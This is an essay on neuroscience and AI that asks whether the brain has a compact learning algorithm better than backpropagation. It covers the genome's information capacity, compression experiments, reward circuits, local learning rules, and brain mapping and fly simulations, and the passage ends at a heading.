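The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is two bits, so the genome holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) compared this capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections. Specifying which of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons is at the other end of a synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A list of all 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

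Some animals have genomes large enough to specify every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection between them needs only about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds 200 million bits.

The human genome therefore can't list the connections that store an adult's knowledge, but it can hold rules for growing connections. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, and a rule about matching molecules on the surfaces of two types of cell can guide millions of axons. The genome can also encode drives such as hunger, and biases that make some things easier to learn. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a compressed model of the organism, which evolution produced over many generations and each individual unpacks as it develops. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024),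 the genome contains both innate expectations about the world and the mechanisms for learning.

Only part of the 750 megabytes can be about the brain, because the genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and much of the genome probably does nothing. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves about 8% of the genome. That would be 60 megabytes, which is still enough for a million lines of computer code.

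A short algorithm can also be very hard to find. Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet researchers needed many years to develop it.

### Compressing a trained network

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability survives when a small "genome" has to describe a large network. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ones and zeros, representing the molecules on its surface. The "genome" was a much smaller network that calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and then used the small one to generate a new large network. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits.

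| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any further training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start.

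The head start didn't make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as ordinary networks that had reached the same score. A network with compressed knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothes a little more slowly than one that started from random settings. Compression did help when the researchers reused only the first layer of a photograph network to read house numbers. With the compressed layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 with an exact copy of the original layer. Compression also helped a simulated cheetah run normally and adapt faster to stronger gravity. Without it, the cheetah often learned to slide along on its back or chin.

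These results weaken Patel's argument that the genome is too small to store a trained model. At 3,500-fold compression, the genome's 750 megabytes could generate 2.6 trillion one-byte connections, about half as many as a frontier model has. But a simple game probably needs few of the 3.3 million connections in the network Shuvaev and colleagues used, so the network was easy to compress. An LLM's knowledge of unrelated facts would be much harder to compress. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that heavily compressed networks could match ordinary ones on simple tasks, such as telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones.

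The experiments don't show that evolution could find such compressed knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent and passed what each large network had learned back to the "genome". Animals can't pass what they learn back to their genomes.

### What animals can do at birth

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hunt as soon as they hatch. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and that humans respond to face-like shapes while still in the womb. Natural selection favours such abilities because an animal that functions at birth is more likely to survive than one that needs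 a month to learn.

Zador says that people spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so a spider's innate abilities are weak evidence about how a person learns physics. Innate abilities also often support learning instead of replacing it. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, their brains immediately start to form a map of the surroundings, but the pups have to learn what goes on the map. Monkeys prefer faces to other things the first time they see a face, but they have to learn to tell individuals apart.

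If human learning depends on many such aids, a machine without them would need more data. But as Sutskever noted, these aids are a poor explanation for recent skills such as mathematics.

### Evidence for a simple algorithm

Byrnes relies on the similarity of different parts of the cortex. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and Zador notes that the areas for vision and hearing have quite similar wiring. If one circuit can learn to see, hear and plan, the genome needs to encode it only once.

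Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested this idea in ferrets, in work published between 1988 and 2000. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The team also trained ferrets to go to one side when they saw a light and to the other when they heard a sound. The ferrets responded correctly to a light even when only the rewired pathway could carry the signal.

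So cortex that normally learns to hear can learn to see. But its cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex, and the vision was blurrier, which suggests that some differences between areas are innate. The experiment also compared only two senses, so it doesn't show that every patch of cortex could learn to reason.

Another argument is that evolution had little time to make people different from other apes. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years, or about 250,000 generations, ago. In 2005 the consortium that sequenced the chimpanzee genome found about 35 million single-letter differences from the human genome, roughly 1% of its letters. Most of these probably have no effect. Evolution may therefore mainly have added more of the brain structures that already existed. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who now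 runs the research organisation Convergent Research, compares this to an AI model, where the code for eight layers is hardly longer than the code for six.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's counts of neurons support this view. Rodents with bigger brains have bigger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human count, would weigh about 35 kilograms. Bigger primate brains have more neurons, but each neuron isn't much larger. The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size.

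Both arguments are about the last step in a long process. They suggest that an algorithm as good as a chimpanzee's could reach human level with few changes, but the chimpanzee's algorithm might be very complicated. Zador similarly thinks human intelligence may be only a small step beyond a mouse's, but in 2019 he considered AI far from matching a mouse. The models of 2026 have reached expert level in mathematics without first learning to move around as well as a mouse, so evolution's route isn't the only one.

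### Thousands of cell types

The brain contains many more kinds of cells than a simple algorithm would seem to need. For the 2023 human brain atlas, researchers measured gene activity in more than three million cell nuclei from three donors. *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* reports that the nuclei fell into 461 clusters and 3,313 smaller groups. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) found 4,998 clusters in mice, 97% of them neuronal.

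It is unclear how many of these differences matter for computation, because two cells can have different active genes and still do the same job. The counts also depend on the method. According to *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, the number of proposed types of one class of cortical neuron has doubled or tripled from one study to the next.

Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the human brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex. These are old structures beneath the cortex that control basic functions such as breathing and hunger. Langlieb and colleagues found the same pattern in mice, with the greatest variety in the midbrain. This is what we would expect if the cortex runs a fairly general learning algorithm and most of the detailed instructions that evolved are elsewhere in the brain. Still, the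 cortex isn't entirely simple, since Langlieb and colleagues mapped 42 types of excitatory neuron there.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm must combine many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Evolution builds up small changes that help, so it is very unlikely to have assembled a complicated algorithm that was useless until the last piece was in place. If there are 20 such innovations, researchers might find a few, build a somewhat better AI, and still face years of work to find the rest.

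The commenter conceded that one innovation could account for most of the benefit. Another reader replied that researchers may not find the parts in the order they evolved. A steam engine copied piece by piece might not run until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed steam engines gradually from simpler ones. Byrnes accepts that the brain has many essential parts, but he thinks an AI built from them would do nothing that LLMs can't until nearly all of them were in place. An early version of the brain that helped a fish survive might be of no use to an AI company. But that doesn't show how many parts there are, and Byrnes's expectation that researchers will finish quickly depends on there being few left to find.

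### Did evolution encode rewards?

In December 2025 Marblestone told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers have neglected the signals that determine what a brain learns. Developers usually train networks towards a mathematically simple goal, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many specific goals for different parts of the brain that switch on at different stages of development. A baby might first get a reward for looking at faces, for example, and later for making eye contact.

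This would explain how a small genome could help so much with learning. Patel noted that a reward function can be a single line of computer code. A thousand lines of 100 characters each would take up 100 kilobytes, less than 1/7,000 of the genome's capacity.

Marblestone builds on a theory by Byrnes, which he describes in an essay for Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem has innate reflexes and its own simple form of vision. Marblestone explains how the two could work together, using a fear of spiders:

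1. An innate circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and makes the person flinch.
2. Another group of neurons receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch.
3. The cortex has by now formed a concept of spiders, so the prediction comes to depend on that concept.
4. Hearing "there's a spider on your back" then causes alarm, although evolution could not have prepared a response to those words.

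Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such predictors. Fruit flies have a similar system on a smaller scale, with about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. The variety of cells in the brainstem and hypothalamus also fits the theory. To connect particular neurons without learning, the genome has to give them distinctive surface molecules, which makes them separate cell types.

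Although Marblestone uses Byrnes's theory, the two disagree about what gives people their advantage, which Byrnes attributes mainly to the cortex. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a summary of his revised series of essays, describes the steering subsystem as the source of human motives and the cortex as a part that largely learns from scratch. Byrnes adds to his existence proof the argument that inventions such as rockets have no obvious connection to anything evolution rewarded on the African savannah. He also thinks AI developers already know about the brain's other useful methods, such as learning to predict future rewards, and use them where they help.

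The spider example partly supports Byrnes, because spoken words can trigger the alarm only if the cortex has already learned what a spider is. But good rewards could help the cortex learn such concepts sooner by directing a child's attention. Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and neither he nor Byrnes reports an experiment in which a richer set of rewards let a network learn from as little data as a child does.

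One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, who had built models of the basal ganglia (structures below the cortex), went further than Marblestone. This reader thinks that the cortex does roughly what LLMs already do, and that LLMs mainly lack an equivalent of the areas beneath it. If so, developers could add to existing models instead of replacing them. They might not need most of what evolution encoded, since an AI has no use for a fear of spiders or a taste for salt. Some useful drives may also be simple enough to write by hand, such as curiosity, which some game-playing programs already imitate with rewards for novelty. The drives that help children learn from other people are probably harder to reproduce.

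### What would it cost to repeat evolution?

Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of how much compute it might take to rediscover everything evolution supplied. Cotra assumed that all the animals alive at a typical moment together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, most of it in nervous systems as simple as a worm's. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

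This is 200 trillion times the compute that xAI used to train Grok 4. The AI chips that exist in late 2026 can sustain 3 × 10²² FLOP/s, so they would need about 100 billion years to do this much computation. It is also 10¹⁷ times the middle estimate of a brain's lifetime compute.

Engineers would probably need far less computation. Most of the animals in the calculation were finding food and avoiding predators, and contributed little or nothing to the design of the human brain. Natural selection also worked on immune systems, digestion and everything else that affects survival. Each life provides it with very little information, mainly how many offspring an animal leaves, while gradient descent calculates how every connection in a network should change. Shuvaev and colleagues call evolution a relatively slow and inefficient algorithm, and Zador thinks an artificial version may be much faster.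 Engineers can also start from working AI models and from what neuroscientists already know about brains.

In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed another reason the anchor could be too low. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, even if it failed on almost every other planet with life. Success on Earth therefore doesn't show that 10⁴¹ FLOP is usually enough. Shulman and Bostrom suggested looking at abilities that evolved more than once, because repeated success is harder to explain as luck. Birds, for example, are capable learners, and Marblestone notes that they have a structure somewhat like the cortex but without its six layers.

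Developers would have to do the search only once, however much compute it took. Anything they found that was as compact as the genome would fit in 750 megabytes, and they could copy it into every new system. Each system would then need only the compute for its own training. So if evolution supplied a great deal of knowledge, a brain-like learner would be harder to find, but it wouldn't take more compute to train.

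## Is the brain's learning rule better than backpropagation?

A brain learns by changing its synapses, so it needs some rule for deciding which ones to change. When a network of neurons gets something wrong, a huge number of connections contributed to the mistake, and working out how much each one should change is called the credit-assignment problem. AI developers solve it with backpropagation, which traces errors backwards through the network. If the brain has a better solution, that could be the missing algorithm behind human learning.

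### Which connection should change?

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The paper models this with a network of one input neuron (seeing the river), one hidden neuron, and two output neurons (sound and smell). All three connections have a weight of 1, so an input of 1 produces 1 at both outputs, but the sound should have been 0. Weakening the connection from the hidden neuron to the sound output would reduce this error. Weakening the connection from the input to the hidden neuron would too, but it would also lower the smell output, which was already correct.

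Backpropagation works as follows:

1. Subtract the correct value from each output. The error is 1 for the sound and 0 for the smell.
2. Multiply each output's error by the weight leading to it from the hidden neuron, and add the results. The hidden neuron's error is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1.
3. Reduce each weight by the learning rate × the sending neuron's activity × the receiving neuron's error.

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first connection and the one to the sound output both fall to 0.8. The next time the bear sees the river, the network's prediction for the sound improves to 0.64, but its prediction for the smell, which had been right, falls to 0.8. Further training corrects the smell prediction.

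In a deep network, step 2 repeats for every layer and includes a factor for how strongly each neuron responds to a small change in its input. A simpler method would be to alter each weight in turn and see whether the error shrinks, but a model with a trillion weights would need a trillion runs for every example. Backpropagation gets the same information with about twice the computation of a single run.

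### What brains seem unable to do

Step 2 uses the forward weights again in reverse, but synapses carry signals mainly in one direction. A brain would need a second set of connections for the errors, with strengths that matched the first set. Backpropagation also works in separate phases, first computing an answer and storing every neuron's activity, then using the stored values as the errors travel back. Another difficulty is that no layer can compute its changes until all the later layers have computed their errors.

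Despite these problems, the brain could still use something close to backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a model of cortical circuits that learns all the time, with no separate phases. The model behaves much like backpropagation when its learning signals are weak, but strong signals also change the neurons' activity, as they do in living brains.

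### The alternatives and their costs

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. His rule takes about one multiplication per synapse and no feedback. But every neuron in the bear's network is active, so the rule would strengthen the connection to the sound output instead of weakening it. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (Feng and Du, 2026) describes three-factor rules, which add a signal that reaches many synapses at once, such as the release of dopamine after a reward. The signal indicates whether the outcome was good or bad but not which synapse was responsible, so identifying it takes many trials in a large network.

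On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a Hebbian method called SoftHebb classified 26% of the test pictures correctly, while backpropagation reached 59% with the same network design. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) raised the Hebbian score to 54% by adding a network-wide signal to guide the direction of changes to the connections.

Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections, so the brain wouldn't need feedback weights that match its forward weights. It works because the forward weights gradually adapt to the random feedback. In the direct version, the output error goes straight to every layer, and all the layers can change at once. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tested this on ImageNet with a small transformer, the type of network behind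 LLMs. The transformer scored 0.7% with direct feedback alignment, compared with 73.6% with backpropagation. Replacing the random connections with small trainable networks raised the score to 66.3%, but Lin and colleagues still divided the transformer into three blocks and used backpropagation inside each.

A backward step on another network was measured at 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 3.45 for backpropagation. This assumes all the layers run in parallel and counts only the slowest one, so the saving is in time and not necessarily in total computation.

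Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed the forward-forward method in 2022. The network processes real examples and false ones, such as a picture with the wrong label. Each layer learns separately to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones, so the network doesn't need to pass errors back through its layers. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) was the first paper to apply the method to ImageNet, and reached 51.6% accuracy.

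Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, compared an improved version of the Forward-Forward algorithm with backpropagation on the same network. Chen's version beat backpropagation on artificial data, but scored 2.4 percentage points lower on pictures in ten categories and 5.9 points lower with 100 categories. It used 7.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4.2 for backpropagation with a standard memory-saving technique, although supporters often expect Forward-Forward to save memory. It scored only 49.4% on a 100-category part of ImageNet, but *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports about 71.6%, so Chen's result isn't a limit for the whole approach.

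Two other proposals let the network's activity settle before any weight changes. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network's "energy" is half the sum of its squared prediction errors. Training pulls the outputs toward the correct answer, and the other neurons' activity shifts until the energy stops changing. Each synapse then changes according to the activity and error next to it. Equilibrium propagation is a more general method for systems that settle in this way. It calculates weight changes by comparing the settled states under slightly different pulls on the output, and for very small pulls these changes equal the ones backpropagation would make.

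In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network that scored 66.2% on ImageNet, compared with 67.7% for backpropagation. Training took 18 days on one GPU, while backpropagation took 36 hours. A faster variant took ten days and scored 65.3%.

| Rule | Largest task on which it matched backpropagation | Best ImageNet score | Main cost |
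|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, with a network-wide signal | None at ImageNet scale | 65.8%, against 69.6% | Needs a signal from outside the synapse |
| Direct feedback alignment, with helper networks | 100 categories of tiny pictures, on an older network design | 66.3%, against 73.6% | Extra networks, and backpropagation inside blocks |
| Forward-forward | Artificial data | 51.6% | Lower accuracy, and more memory in Chen's test |
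| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 66.2%, against 67.7% | 7 to 12 times the training time |

Researchers have paid less attention to language. *SOLO* (2026) extends local learning, in which parts of a network learn separately, to language models with a billion parameters, but frontier models are thousands of times larger. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a brain-inspired language model that its developers also trained without tracing errors back through earlier text. Trained this way, it could still model language, but its prediction error rose from about 0.65 to between 0.75 and 1.05, and it could no longer match concepts between languages. The developers had not designed it for this kind of training, so a model designed for it might lose less performance.

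Local rules may be more useful on other hardware. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) notes that they could save energy where moving data is the bottleneck. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024), Wang, Müller and colleagues used an optical device to help train a language model on film dialogue by direct feedback alignment.

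### Settling first, then learning

Most of this research treats backpropagation as the standard to match. Song and colleagues argue that the brain uses a better method, which they call prospective configuration. Neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent.

In the bear's network, this means holding the sound output at 0 and the smell output at 1. The hidden neuron settles at 2/3, the average of the 1 predicted from the input, the 0 that fits the sound and the 1 that fits the smell. At that level the network would predict too weak a salmon smell, so the rule strengthens the connection to the smell output and weakens the other two. After one update at the same learning rate, the sound prediction falls to 0.85 and the smell prediction only to 0.97. The unwanted change in smell is 17% as large as the correction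 to the sound, compared with 56% under backpropagation.

Song and colleagues then compared the two rules on larger networks, choosing the best learning rate for each. Most tests used pictures of clothing in ten categories and a four-layer network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, which has fewer than 30,000 connections. Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every picture, as they must in an animal, and it did better with few examples. In a test of forgetting, the network switched between two tasks every four updates, each task with five types of clothing. With prospective configuration, it forgot less of the old task and relearned it faster. The advantage was particularly large when the researchers kept shuffling the meanings of half the labels. They show the gains as learning curves, not as a single ratio.

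The rule also did better in networks of up to 15 layers trained on images of clothing, on colour photographs and in three simple control tasks. In one experiment on human learning, people learned to resist a push in one direction when the background was blue and in the other direction when it was red. When the push they had learned to expect on blue later came with a red background, they also adjusted what they expected on blue. A small network showed the same effect with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation.

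The networks were small, which limits what these results imply for AI. Song and colleagues chose small ones partly because large networks exceed 95% accuracy on the clothing pictures with either rule, which is too high to show a difference. The activity also took about 60 steps to settle before each update. Each step needs a forward and a backward calculation, so an update takes about 40 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation. On a GPU, the network would have to learn from 40 times fewer examples for the total arithmetic to be equal. Changing the weights at every step reduces the arithmetic, and Song and colleagues hope that the activity could settle much faster on analogue chips.

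Song and colleagues' gains come from holding the output firmly at the correct answer. Kerjan and colleagues instead used small pulls on the output, which make predictive coding imitate backpropagation, so their success on ImageNet is not evidence that those gains last at larger scale.

### Knowledge per connection and knowledge per word

Hinton spent years looking for the brain's learning rule, but by 2023 he suspected that backpropagation was better. He told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, even though large language models had at most about a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion. By those figures, GPT-4 held more than 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain.

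But a model that trains on 50,000 times as many words as a person and ends up knowing 500 times as much has learned only a hundredth as much from each word. A brain has a vast number of connections and little experience, so it may use connections wastefully to learn more from each event. Hinton's ratio also depends on more than the learning rule, since the visual cortex seems to store many copies of the same edge detector.

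People who think the brain has the better method point to continual learning. A person can learn Spanish without forgetting how to drive, and gets better at a job over years. Ordinary networks trained on one task and then another tend to forget the first, a problem that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Developers avoid this by mixing all the training material, and then usually freeze the weights before release. An agent can write notes for itself, but the notes don't change the network.

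Song and colleagues' experiment suggests that the learning rule contributes to the difference. Other features of the brain could also protect old memories, such as replay during sleep and sparse activity, which limits how many synapses an event affects. Developers could add both to a network that uses backpropagation. Continual learning is therefore good evidence that the brain has something current AI lacks, but weaker evidence that it is a better learning rule.

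Beren Millidge, one of Song's co-authors, has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". A reader who quoted this to Byrnes added that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that researchers have already found most of what matters. But developers train all of those designs with backpropagation, so their similar results may reflect a limit of that method.

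Byrnes disagrees with Millidge. He points out that people keep learning and plan with a model of the world, that their brains don't learn by direct imitation as LLMs do, and that the cortex's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. He also argues that a correct theory of the cortex would let someone build a simulation with human abilities, and nobody has built one. Millidge could be right about how the cortex learns to predict while Byrnes is right that prediction isn't enough. In that case, developers could add the missing parts to existing networks without replacing backpropagation.

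### How much could a better rule save?

Training a model takes about three times as much compute per token as running it, so even a rule that found every weight change using no compute would cut training compute per token by only a factor of three. Any further gain would have to come from learning more from each token. At the middle estimate of the brain's compute, a person's lifetime compute is 500 times smaller than Grok 4's training compute. For the learning rule to explain that whole gap, even with the threefold saving, a network of the same size would have to learn about 170 times as much from each token as it does with backpropagation.

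No known rule comes close to this. The rules that do well on ImageNet approach backpropagation's accuracy but don't exceed it, and the clearest gains in learning speed have been in tiny networks. Better ways of using the errors that backpropagation computes have also reduced compute only modestly. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon, a newer method for adjusting the weights, needed about half the compute of the usual method.

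Much larger savings in data have come from changes that kept backpropagation. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN trained on about 38 days of play for each Atari game, whereas EfficientZero V2 needed two hours to beat the human score in most of its games. This reduction of about 450 times came largely from a world model, planning and heavier reuse of experience. Those methods save data but use more computation. An undiscovered learning rule might save both, but the evidence so far gives more reason to expect gains of several orders of magnitude from a system's design and use of experience than from the learning rule alone.

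## Could brain maps and recordings reveal how the brain learns?

Researchers can look for the brain's own learning rule in brain tissue instead of inventing rules and testing them on computers. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. Recordings of activity add the signals that pass through those synapses. Zador and colleagues argue that maps, recordings and tools for switching chosen cells on and off let researchers extract specific algorithms from the brain for the first time.

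### How researchers make a connectome

In the standard method of brain mapping, researchers cut hardened brain tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope, because the finest axons are too thin for an ordinary light microscope. Software stacks the images into a three-dimensional block and follows every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or merges two, so people check and correct the result, a step called proofreading. Other programs find the synapses and predict which chemical each neuron releases, which helps to show whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

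Mapping even a fly's brain is slow. FlyWire, the first map of a whole adult fly brain, started from 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, followed in September 2026. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that this map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI did much of the tracing.

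| Map | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Adult female fly, brain only (FlyWire) | 2024 | About 139,000 | More than 50 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | About 84,000 | More than 500 million |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord (BANC) | 2026 | About 156,000 | 42 million |
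| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | 124 million |

The last two maps cover the same parts of the same species, yet one has three times as many synapses. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two teams detected and counted synapses, so the counts are less exact than they look.

### The cost of mapping a mouse

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites a projection by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping one would take about 15 years and 10 billion dollars. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reports that the cost per neuron has fallen from 16,500 dollars for the worm to roughly 100 dollars in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At 100 dollars per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost 7 billion dollars, and mapping a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion.

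Proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the projected cost of a mouse map, Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, estimates. Payne's non-profit, E11 Bio, is trying to remove most of that work by labelling the neurons before imaging them. Its method, called PRISM, works as follows:

1. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins.
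2. Each neuron picks up a random few of the viruses and fills with the matching proteins, which together act as a barcode. There are 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, possible combinations.
3. The researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells to five times its original width, so that a light microscope can see details that would otherwise need an electron microscope.
4. They stain and photograph the tissue repeatedly to read the barcodes.
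5. Software uses the barcodes to tell neighbouring neurons apart and to rejoin pieces of the same neuron across gaps.

*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which barcodes let software follow a labelled neuron eight times as far before making a mistake. The pilot covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, about 1/50,000 of a mouse brain. In December 2024, Payne predicted that mapping an entire mouse brain would be possible within five years at a hundredth of the projected cost. That timeline would require the mapped volume to grow roughly tenfold every year.

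Nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain by late 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes its work on fish and mice as ongoing. In 2023 Google and several universities began to map a region around the mouse hippocampus that makes up only 2 to 3% of the brain. But an AI company could afford a map of the whole mouse brain if it expected the map to reveal a much better algorithm, because Wellcome's estimate of the cost is about 1% of what companies now spend on AI chips and data centres each year.

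### Recording many neurons at once

Electrodes can detect individual spikes, and modern probes record from thousands of neurons in several brain areas at once. To record from more neurons, researchers give an animal a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, which flows into a neuron when it fires. They film the glow through a microscope and can now record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but the glow fades too slowly to separate one spike from the next. Newer proteins respond to voltage directly and show individual spikes, so far in tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish.

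No one has yet recorded every spike from at least 95% of any animal's neurons during any behavior, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. The report describes this as plausible within a few years for brains of under a million neurons. It also describes a growing mismatch between brain maps and recordings, because the maps are getting larger faster.

MICrONS is unusual because it includes both a brain map and recordings. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched video clips, then sliced and mapped the same piece of cortex. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, has described the value of getting structure and function from one experiment (Princeton University, 2025).

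### What models built from maps can predict

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a simulation of the fly's brain. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs and fired when they reached a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the team adjusted only one value, the effect of a single synapse. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions.

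Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, built a model with more fitted parameters. They took the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system and fitted 734 parameters, such as how quickly each type responds, by training the network to detect motion in ordinary video. They didn't use any recordings from flies. The simulated neurons then behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. Some, for example, responded only to movement in one direction, as the same cells do in a fly. The wiring and the task together were therefore enough to recover much of what each cell does. But the training used backpropagation, so the result doesn't show how a fly's brain came to work that way.

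In 2025, Eric Wang, Tolias and colleagues published "digital twins" of mouse visual cortex, built without wiring data. They trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching films. With a little extra data from a new mouse, the network could predict how that animal's neurons would respond to new videos, and even to patterns of dots unlike anything in its training. It also helped to predict the anatomical type of neurons in the MICrONS data. Researchers can run experiments on such a twin that would take far too long on a mouse. However, the twin imitates what the cortex does after learning, and it was trained by the standard AI method.

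### Putting the fly in a body

In two 2026 papers, researchers ran maps of the whole nervous system inside simulated flies. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues kept every setting from Shiu's model and first tested 15 pathways whose function was known from experiments. Seven behaved as expected and stopped working when the researchers shuffled the wiring. Generally, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. One failure was in the fly's escape jump, where the real connection is mostly electrical but the map contains only chemical synapses.

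The simulated fly, when placed in a body, reached 95% of 32 odour sources in arenas full of obstacles, compared with 18% with shuffled wiring and about 7% with random walking. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the setup and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating, while the simulated brain contributed only a single number for how attractive the odour was. The fly's success is therefore weaker evidence that the wiring produces navigation than it first appears.

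Muñoz Arias also simulated both complete fly maps without training. Sugar made the simulated flies extend their mouthparts, and their legs resisted a push. They couldn't coordinate six legs to walk or stay stable in flight until Muñoz Arias added engineered controllers. Shuffling connections among neurons of the same type preserved the feeding response, but keeping the connections in place and shuffling their synapse counts almost eliminated it. This innate behaviour therefore seems to depend on rules about cell types, which fit easily in a genome.

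Training can make up for what a map lacks. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for example, trains a controller whose design is the fly's wiring. But a trained controller is weak evidence about the wiring. A critique cited by Muñoz Arias showed that even a worm's connectome can steer a fly's body if a learned program translates its output.

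### Forty years with the worm's map

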